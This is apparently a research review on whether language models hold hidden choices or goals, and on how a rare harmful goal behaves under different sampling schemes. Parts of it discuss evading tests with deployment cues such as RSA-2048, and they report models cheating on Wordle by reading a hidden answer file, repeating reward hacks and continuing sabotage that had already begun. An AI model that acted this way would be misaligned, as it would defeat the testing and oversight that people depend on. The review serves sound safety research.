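Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes the argument more precise. Suppose someone tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contains the same text, so the network's internal state is also the same. If the model later names 7 in one run and 3 in another, the difference must have arisen when the software sampled those answers, so no choice specific to either run existed before then.

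Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. People can make the same mistake about a model's reasons. When Shkolnikov asked models why they had chosen an option, their explanations matched whichever option was already in the text, so a model can give a reason that did not cause its choice.

This does not rule out a hidden choice that is the same in every run. A network could compute "7" from the prompt alone and use it for all later answers. Repeated sampling would give 7 every time, but it would also do so if the network computed nothing in advance and favored 7 when asked.

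Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with ten numbered options. When the instructions only told the model to choose an option secretly, its later answers were spread across the options. When they also stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In a third version, the software sampled a choice and added it to the conversation, and the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of cases. The models could thus keep to a choice reliably once it was in their text.

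### Secret numbers and changing answers

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* by Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tests whether language models make a hidden choice when told to. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. The test is whether a model's probabilities of saying "yes" to the ten questions add up to 1, as they must if it picks one number and answers honestly.

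For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered "no" to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o came close to the correct sum, with 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, but its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3 and 0.08 for 1 to 20, so the close result was probably a coincidence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never commit to a number. An ideal mixture never commits to one in advance either, but its probabilities still add up to 1, because exactly one of the ten numbers must be the answer. The low totals therefore also show that most of these models were not behaving like a mixture over numbers.

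A LessWrong post, *There is no one there*, supports the same conclusion with an experiment by Gunnar Zarncke at a temperature of zero, where the model always outputs the most probable token. After the same opening, a Mistral model indicated that its number was above 50 in response to one question and 50 or below in response to another. Claude Opus 4.6 gave similar results. Without random draws, a hidden number that governed the answers would have led to the same half of the range both times. An ideal mixture would have done so too, because one half has to be more probable however the question is worded.

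Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model's hidden choice changes during a game. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects, and a second model asked yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the first model which target it had picked. GPT-4o named a different target than it had on the previous turn 43% of the time with numbers and 23% of the time with objects. Across all the models, the rate ranged from 11% to 100%, and nearly every game contained at least one change.

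Luo and colleagues interpret this as drift in the model's internal goal. Shkolnikov objects that each question reveals only what the model favors at that moment. In Shkolnikov's tests, similar changes appeared when the instructions did not state a choice for the models to remember, and almost disappeared when they did.

Some drift would occur even in an ideal mixture, because Luo and colleagues mostly used a temperature of zero. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and divides the rest among the other nine numbers. When asked whether its number is 7, it gives the more probable answer, "no", which rules out the most probable number. It then has to name a different number, even though it has not lost track of any earlier choice.

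Contradictions within a game are also weak evidence that a model didn't choose an object at the start. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o pick an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. Only 13.5% of games ended without a contradiction. When the researchers told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, that figure rose only to 27.5%. Most failures in that version must have come from ordinary errors rather than the lack of a fixed object.

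### Writing the choice down

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes text that the user doesn't see. If it writes "my word is lamp" there, the word is randomly sampled and becomes part of the model's input. The model has then chosen an object in the ordinary sense, and it can choose different objects in different runs even when the visible conversation is the same. Shanahan and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote.

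*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that such private text is necessary for keeping a secret. If two words still fit the public conversation, some guess requires a different reply for each word. An agent that sees only the public conversation has the same reply probabilities whichever word is secret, so it can't be sure of replying correctly in both cases.

The proof assumes the secret is fixed in advance. An agent without a secret word could still play a whole game of Hangman without contradicting itself, as long as each reply fit at least one word consistent with its earlier replies. To detect a missing secret, Baldelli and colleagues made copies of each game after four turns. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in the others they asked whether each of five candidates was the word, including the one named in the first copy. The model passed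 if it confirmed that word and rejected the other four. They played 50 games for each combination of model and memory.

| Model | Public conversation only | All private reasoning kept | Short private notes, rewritten each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

The scores in the first column are about what an ideal mixture would get. With five equally likely words, the mixture confirms the named word with probability 1/5 and rejects each of the others with probability 4/5, so it passes in about 8% of games, and less often if more words are possible. A low score shows that the model had no secret word, but not that it would play badly in a single game.

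Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve information from the conversation, scored between 0% and 14%, because the secret was never in the conversation. Private notes were less reliable in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Qwen3 32B passed 18% of those tests with rewritten notes, often failing because it revealed the illness.

How long a written choice lasts depends on the software. Baldelli and colleagues report, citing 2025 documentation, that standard chat interfaces deleted private reasoning after each turn. They recorded the resulting failures in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the software keeps the reasoning for a whole task, a model that draws a goal and writes it there at the start samples once per episode.

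Deleting the model's reasoning after each turn does not necessarily make its answers erratic. Suppose that on every turn the model privately draws a new object from those that fit its earlier answers, answers for that object, and then loses the record of which object it drew. Its public answers have the same probabilities as if it had kept one object throughout, because redrawing the object each turn is another way to carry out the history-weighted mixture.

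A model can also use private reasoning to construct a consistent story after the fact. Huang and colleagues tested models on a trick in which the player thinks of four numbers, then shuffles and discards them until one is left. That number always equals one set aside earlier. Without reasoning text, most models named two matching numbers in fewer than 6% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in all 150. But the researchers had scripted the model's earlier replies ("Okay! I've got 4 numbers"), so DeepSeek-R1 probably picked its numbers only after the final question and then worked through the trick from the beginning.

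### Plans that form before the words

A network can also make a choice before writing it down. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, patterns of activity for possible rhyme words appear at the line break, before the second line begins. They could change how the second line ended by suppressing one of these patterns at the line break and adding another. The same change at other positions had no effect.

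Attempts to find such plans in open models have had mixed results:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing the activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that a similar change altered the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words before the rhyme changed too, but they did not make the new rhyme any more likely.
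- Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, and more easily in larger models. Only Gemma-3-27B actually relied on that activity to produce the rhyme.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan at the line break in smaller models, which chose the rhyme only as they wrote it. Its methods could have missed a plan spread over many parts of the network, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is hundreds of times larger or more.

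This kind of planning probably gets stronger as models get larger, so results from small models may be weak evidence about the largest ones. Ma and Rui's result also shows that information can be readable inside a network without affecting its output.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated how probable "yes" and "no" would be if the verdict came next. In the main tests, the preference reached about 88% and stopped changing 17 to 31 tokens before the answer became visible. The preference settled on wrong answers as well as right ones. Changing the network's activity shifted this preference but did not reliably change the answer the model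 then wrote.

*Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that supported different answers. As a Qwen model began to answer, a simple test of its internal activity predicted almost perfectly which document it would follow. The same kind of test was much less accurate at the end of the prompt, before the answer began.

This is all consistent with Shkolnikov's argument. A plan at the line break depends only on the preceding text, so every new attempt at the second line starts from the same plan, even if that plan includes several candidate rhymes. The prompt and training could likewise produce a goal before the model acts. The model would then pursue that goal in every run on that prompt, much as most of the diffusion robots always turned the block in one direction.

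### How stable a persona is

A chat model usually starts with a strong preference for one role, because it is trained and instructed to act as a helpful assistant. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the instructions describe that character only briefly. The conversation adds detail and can override the description. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others.

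The mixture offers one explanation. Only the agent's own steps changed the weights in the corridor, but in a conversation the user's messages can change them too, since what people write depends on whom they are addressing. Suppose a model gives the role of assistant a weight of 90% and the role of rejected lover 10%, and a user sends messages that are three times as common in conversations with a rejected lover as in conversations with an assistant. Two such messages raise the rejected lover's weight to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%, before counting the effect of the model's own replies.

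A persona that depends on the text should be most stable when the text keeps stating it. That fits Shkolnikov's result that stated choices hardly drifted, although a secret option is much simpler than a character. Luo and colleagues present their guessing game as a test of persona stability. Training Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its answers close to its first one reduced drift from 37% of turns to 14%. Huang and colleagues suggest that recent text outweighs earlier commitments, and that this explains why other researchers have seen agents drift from their goals and identities in long simulations, but they did not test this explanation on goals or personas.

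A stable persona may not pursue the goal in its description. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, a model played a trading system that had profited from inside information, and a manager asked whether it had received any non-public information. In some runs, the instructions added that the system's objective was to maximize returns. With one wording of the questions, this addition raised Gemma's preference for hiding the truth by 12 percentage points when hiding it protected the profits, and by 3 points when hiding it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the added objective should have made them more honest when hiding the truth forfeited the profits.

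The instruction may have evoked a dishonest trader more than it gave the model a goal. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on questions testing whether they understood which answer would cost money.

### Evidence for a goal held throughout

An agent that reads its own earlier actions can behave as consistently as one that has held a single goal from the start, so consistent behavior alone can't show which kind an agent is. Changing the record of earlier actions can separate the two. In the corridor with policies that slip 10% of the time, an agent that infers its goal from the record steps left with probability 0.82 after one step left. If the record, including the agent's position, is edited to show a step right instead, that probability falls to 0.18. An agent that stores the left goal outside the record still steps left with probability 0.9.

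If the agent has private notes, the same test applies to them. If the notes hold the goal, replacing "left" with "right" in them should reverse the agent's behavior. If the behavior doesn't change, the goal must be stored elsewhere, or the agent is following its public record.

Researchers at Anthropic ran a small version of this test inside a network in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked Claude Opus 4.1 which word a sentence brought to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked afterward whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. It accepted the word as intended more often when the researchers added activity representing "bread" to the network at positions before the forced reply, but adding it after the reply did not have a similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the model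 must have been using its earlier internal state as well as the text.

They call this requirement *internality*: an internal state must affect the model's report of it without passing through text the model has written. Similarly, a goal the model holds should affect its actions without passing through that text. The experiment covers one word, which the researchers supplied, and one turn, and they describe such abilities as highly unreliable in the models they tested.

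Language models can at least keep an unwritten idea active for longer than a single token. When researchers told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, its internal activity represented aquariums as it wrote. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found the same effect in every model it tested, even one with only 270 million parameters. Here too, the idea came from the prompt rather than from a choice by the model.

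Stronger evidence would come from an episode where two goals require the same actions at first and different ones later. Researchers would have to read the goal from the network's activity during the shared part, use it to predict the later actions, and show that changing the activity changes those actions even when the text stays the same. If the goal also varies between runs on the same prompt, the difference must come from a randomly drawn token. The earliest the model could have chosen between the goals is therefore the first token, in public or private text, where two runs differ.

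## A harmful goal with a small share of the posterior

How long an agent keeps a goal matters most when one of the candidate goals is harmful. Suppose a harmful goal has posterior weight 0.01 and an episode has 100 decisions. For simplicity, suppose also that the harmful goal's policy takes a harmful action at every decision and the other policies never do.

An agent that redraws its goal at every decision has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing an episode without harm, so about 63% of its episodes contain at least one harmful action. An agent that draws once per episode causes harm in only 1% of episodes, but all 100 actions in those episodes are harmful. Both agents take one harmful action per episode on average.

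Which agent is more dangerous depends on what the harm requires. If a plan needs harmful actions at five particular decisions in a row, the agent that redraws its goal at every decision carries it out with probability 0.01^5, or 10^(−10). The agent that keeps its goal carries it out with probability 0.01, making it a hundred million times as likely to do so.

| What the harm requires | Redrawing at every decision | One draw per episode |
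|---|---|---|
| One harmful action at any time | 63% | 1% |
| Two at any time | 26% | 1% |
| Four at any time | 1.8% | 1% |
| Five at any time | 0.3% | 1% |
| Five in a row, starting at any time | 1 in 105 million | 1% |
| Five in a row at given decisions | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Redrawing the goal at every decision is much riskier than keeping one goal for the whole episode when the harm takes a single action, such as publishing a password. Copying data out of a company over several days and hiding the traces takes many coordinated actions, so an agent that keeps its goal is far more likely to manage it.

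The history-weighted mixture gives the same probabilities as a single draw. Its first action is harmful with probability 0.01. No harmless policy would have taken that action, so Bayes' rule then gives the harmful goal a weight of 1, and the five-action plan has probability 0.01 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.01.

The jump is nearly as large when the policies are noisy. Suppose the harmful policy takes the harmful action 90% of the time and the others take it by mistake 0.1% of the time. One harmful action raises the harmful goal's weight from 1% to 90%, and the chance that the next action is harmful from 1% to 81%. If the first action is harmless instead, the weight falls from 1% to 0.1%.

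An operator who can end an episode right after the first harmful action therefore prevents far more harmful actions if the agent keeps its goal than if it redraws its goal at every decision. With perfect policies, the average number of harmful actions per episode falls from 1 to 0.01 for the agent that keeps its goal, but only to 0.63 for the one that redraws.

### Finding the harmful goal by testing

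A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the harmful goal at least once needs 299 independent draws, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the agent draws once per episode, that means 299 episodes, or 29,900 decisions if each episode runs for 100. If it redraws at every decision, 299 decisions are enough, and a single episode of 500 decisions would have a 99.3% chance of revealing the goal.

When the agent draws once per episode, the tester could save effort by stopping each episode after the first decision, but only if the harmful policy takes a harmful action at that decision. If it behaves like the others until decision 80, none of the shortened episodes will reveal it.

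Even 299 clean episodes may not be enough for a widely used system. A harmful goal with a weight of 1 in 10,000 would go undetected in such a test 97% of the time, but it would control about 100 of the next million episodes.

Training may also draw the goal only once, as it did for most of the block-turning robots. A weight of 0.01 then means a 1% chance that this particular model has the harmful goal. Every copy of the model has the same goal, so a tester who runs more episodes gets no new draws.

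More test episodes can still help if the harmful policy sometimes reveals itself. If it reveals itself in every episode, one episode is enough to tell whether the model is harmful. If it reveals itself in 1% of test episodes, 299 clean ones lower the probability that the model is harmful from 1% to 0.05%. If it never reveals itself in tests, the probability stays at 1% even after a million clean episodes. A developer would have to train 299 models separately to have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful model to study.

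A shared draw also changes how harm is distributed. Over a million episodes, the expected number of harmful ones is 10,000 either way. With a separate draw for each episode, the total would almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. With one shared draw, the total is zero with probability 99% and a million with probability 1%. In the 1% case, a company that used copies of the model to check each other's work would have no harmless copy to do the checking.

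### Consulting the policies instead of drawing one

Sampling gives a harmful goal of weight 0.01 control of about 1% of decisions, however often the agent draws. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a rule that never samples a goal. Their agent, the imitator, learns to act like a human demonstrator and can ask the demonstrator to choose an action. It has a posterior over policies the demonstrator might be following, and some of these candidates may be harmful. At each step, the imitator does the following:

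1. Rank the policies by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the policies above it. The designer sets α, which is a small number.
2. Give each action the *lowest* probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
3. Sample an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the demonstrator chooses instead.
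4. Update the weights only on actions the demonstrator chose.

Because of step 4, the imitator's own actions never count as evidence, so one harmful action can't make the next one more likely.

Suppose the correct policy has weight 0.99, a harmful one has weight 0.01, and α is 0.001, so the imitator keeps both. While the two policies agree, the imitator acts alone. When the harmful policy calls for a harmful action, each action has probability zero under at least one of the two policies, so the demonstrator chooses. That choice contradicts the harmful policy and removes it from the posterior after one query, before it has done any damage.

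The method can work even when harmful policies have most of the weight, as long as the imitator keeps the correct one. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the correct policy starts with weight w, the probability that the imitator never drops it is at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this bound is 99%. They also prove that queries become rarer over time, and that events the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts instead.

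The bounds are very loose, however. With those values and two possible actions, the imitator could ask for help at every step for nearly five quadrillion steps without exceeding the limit on queries. It did much better in the paper's simulation, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate policies. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

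### Objections and replies

Cohen presented the method to AI safety researchers in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The *inner alignment problem* is that a training process can select a model that has its own goal and may behave well until it has a good opportunity to pursue that goal. One reader thought the imitator sampled one of the top few policies, and Cohen replied, "No models are ever sampled."

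Much of the discussion was about how often the imitator would have to ask. Paul Christiano described a case with N policies, only one of them correct, where some harmful policy disagrees at each of N decisions. The imitator then has to ask every time, so the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed, but expected early queries to each rule out a large share of the candidates. If each query halved them, 20 queries would reduce a million candidates to one.

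Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when there are two actions and policies never randomize. If the harmful policies together have weight at most ε, the agent takes an action without querying when the policies choosing it outweigh those choosing the other by more than ε, because the harmful policies alone can't account for that difference. If the correct policy has weight at least δ, the number of queries is about log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is roughly 17.

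Christiano thought ε/δ could be 2^100 or more. In the priors they were discussing, each extra bit of program length halves a policy's weight, so a harmful policy that is 100 bits shorter than the correct one starts with 2^100 times the correct policy's weight. Cohen guessed that harmful policies would be longer, because they have to work out what the demonstrator would do and when to stop doing it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than a subroutine it generates. They did not settle this question, and whether the method is practical depends on the answer.

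Koen Holtman showed what happens if α is too large. With ten billion equally likely policies and α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of them, so it has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping the correct one. If it drops the correct one, the policies it keeps could all behave well at first and then turn harmful at the same step, and the imitator would detect no disagreement. Cohen replied that a small enough α prevents this. The designer still has to guess the correct policy's weight to choose α, and the paper lists this among its main weaknesses.

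Kosoy also pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless policy. For example, one doctor might treat an illness with drug A and another with drug B, which are safe alone but dangerous together. An agent that redraws its policy every day could prescribe both, although neither doctor's policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask the demonstrator as long as it kept both doctors' policies, because each policy gives the other doctor's drug zero probability.

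Evan Hubinger first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process. Hubinger still worried that ordinary training finds something like the single most probable model, leaving no others to consult. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik also raised the worry about correlated errors. Cohen agreed that such errors were possible and claimed a solution only for ideal Bayesian reasoning. As with a shared draw, if 20 networks all have the same harmful goal, they will agree with each other when disagreement is most needed.

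Kosoy proposed testing as another safeguard, since a model that gets through n simulated environments without failing has a risk of failure of about 1/n. Hubinger accepted this for a model that turns harmful at random, but not for one that waits for a cue. His example of a cue was the factorization of RSA-2048, which testers could not fake because the number is too large for them to factor. Kosoy answered that a model can't recognize deployment if the real environment comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Hubinger doubted that anyone could arrange this for a useful model, because any access to internet text would reveal details such as the year.

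### Whether misbehavior clusters in language models

If a language model behaves like the history-weighted mixture, one harmful answer should make others more likely in the same conversation, whereas if it redraws with fixed weights, harmful answers should be scattered. *Emergent misalignment* is a natural place to test this. It occurs when fine-tuning (further training) on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

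The usual test can't distinguish the two patterns because it scores single answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, reports results for fine-tuned models that each answered eight questions 150 times. The model trained on a dataset of aesthetic preferences gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 (5.9%) were misaligned. If every answer were drawn independently at that rate, about 45% of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one misaligned answer. If a single role were sampled for each conversation, only about 6% would, and those would be misaligned throughout. Nobody seems to have published conversation-level counts for fine-tuned models, so the evidence is indirect.

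Some evidence suggests that harmful choices are scattered across decisions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning, a model playing a given character answers the same question less consistently. But its answers would also vary if it settled on a different role each time it was asked. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that some misaligned reasoning models name a different persona in their reasoning before they answer. This could keep them in that role for as long as the text remains in their input.

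Harmful answers can also cluster because of the topic. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 whose training data included poisonous recipes. These models gave more misaligned answers when a question had a maritime theme, such as planning a seafood dinner rather than an ordinary one. A long conversation about seafood could therefore contain many harmful answers even if each were an independent draw.

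Experiments that vary earlier text in the conversation come closer to testing the mechanism. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), harmful answers in the prompt made some models broadly misaligned when the prompt presented them as behavior to continue, but not when it presented them as material to consult. The mixture would predict this difference, because the answers are evidence about the model's role only when they are presented as its own rather than as a quoted document.

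Some released models also cheat repeatedly. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games, and hid a file containing the answer. Two of five models never cheated in this setup. The other three often played several games before they first cheated, but once one had read the file, it almost always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this behavior addictive and consider it deliberate. However, a model that has found the file also knows where to look next time, so the repetition may partly reflect new knowledge instead of a changed goal. Moving the file between games would help separate these explanations.

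*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by giving agents a new problem. Within one conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat again on the new problem, although their instructions forbade it. They may have learned from the acceptance that nobody enforced the rule, which is a belief about the world rather than about their role.

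Ordinary mistakes also cluster, so a model can take a run of bad actions without having a harmful goal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that inserting more errors into the record of a model's earlier turns led it to make more errors late in a long task, and that this happened in larger models too.

The effect of a harmful record can also be small. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) had four Claude models work as AI safety researchers and found that none started sabotaging the research unprompted. When the record showed that sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. These rates are far below the 81% in the noisy example above. The institute considers this evidence less direct because models may rarely encounter such records in practice, but it notes that one model could take over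 another's unfinished work.
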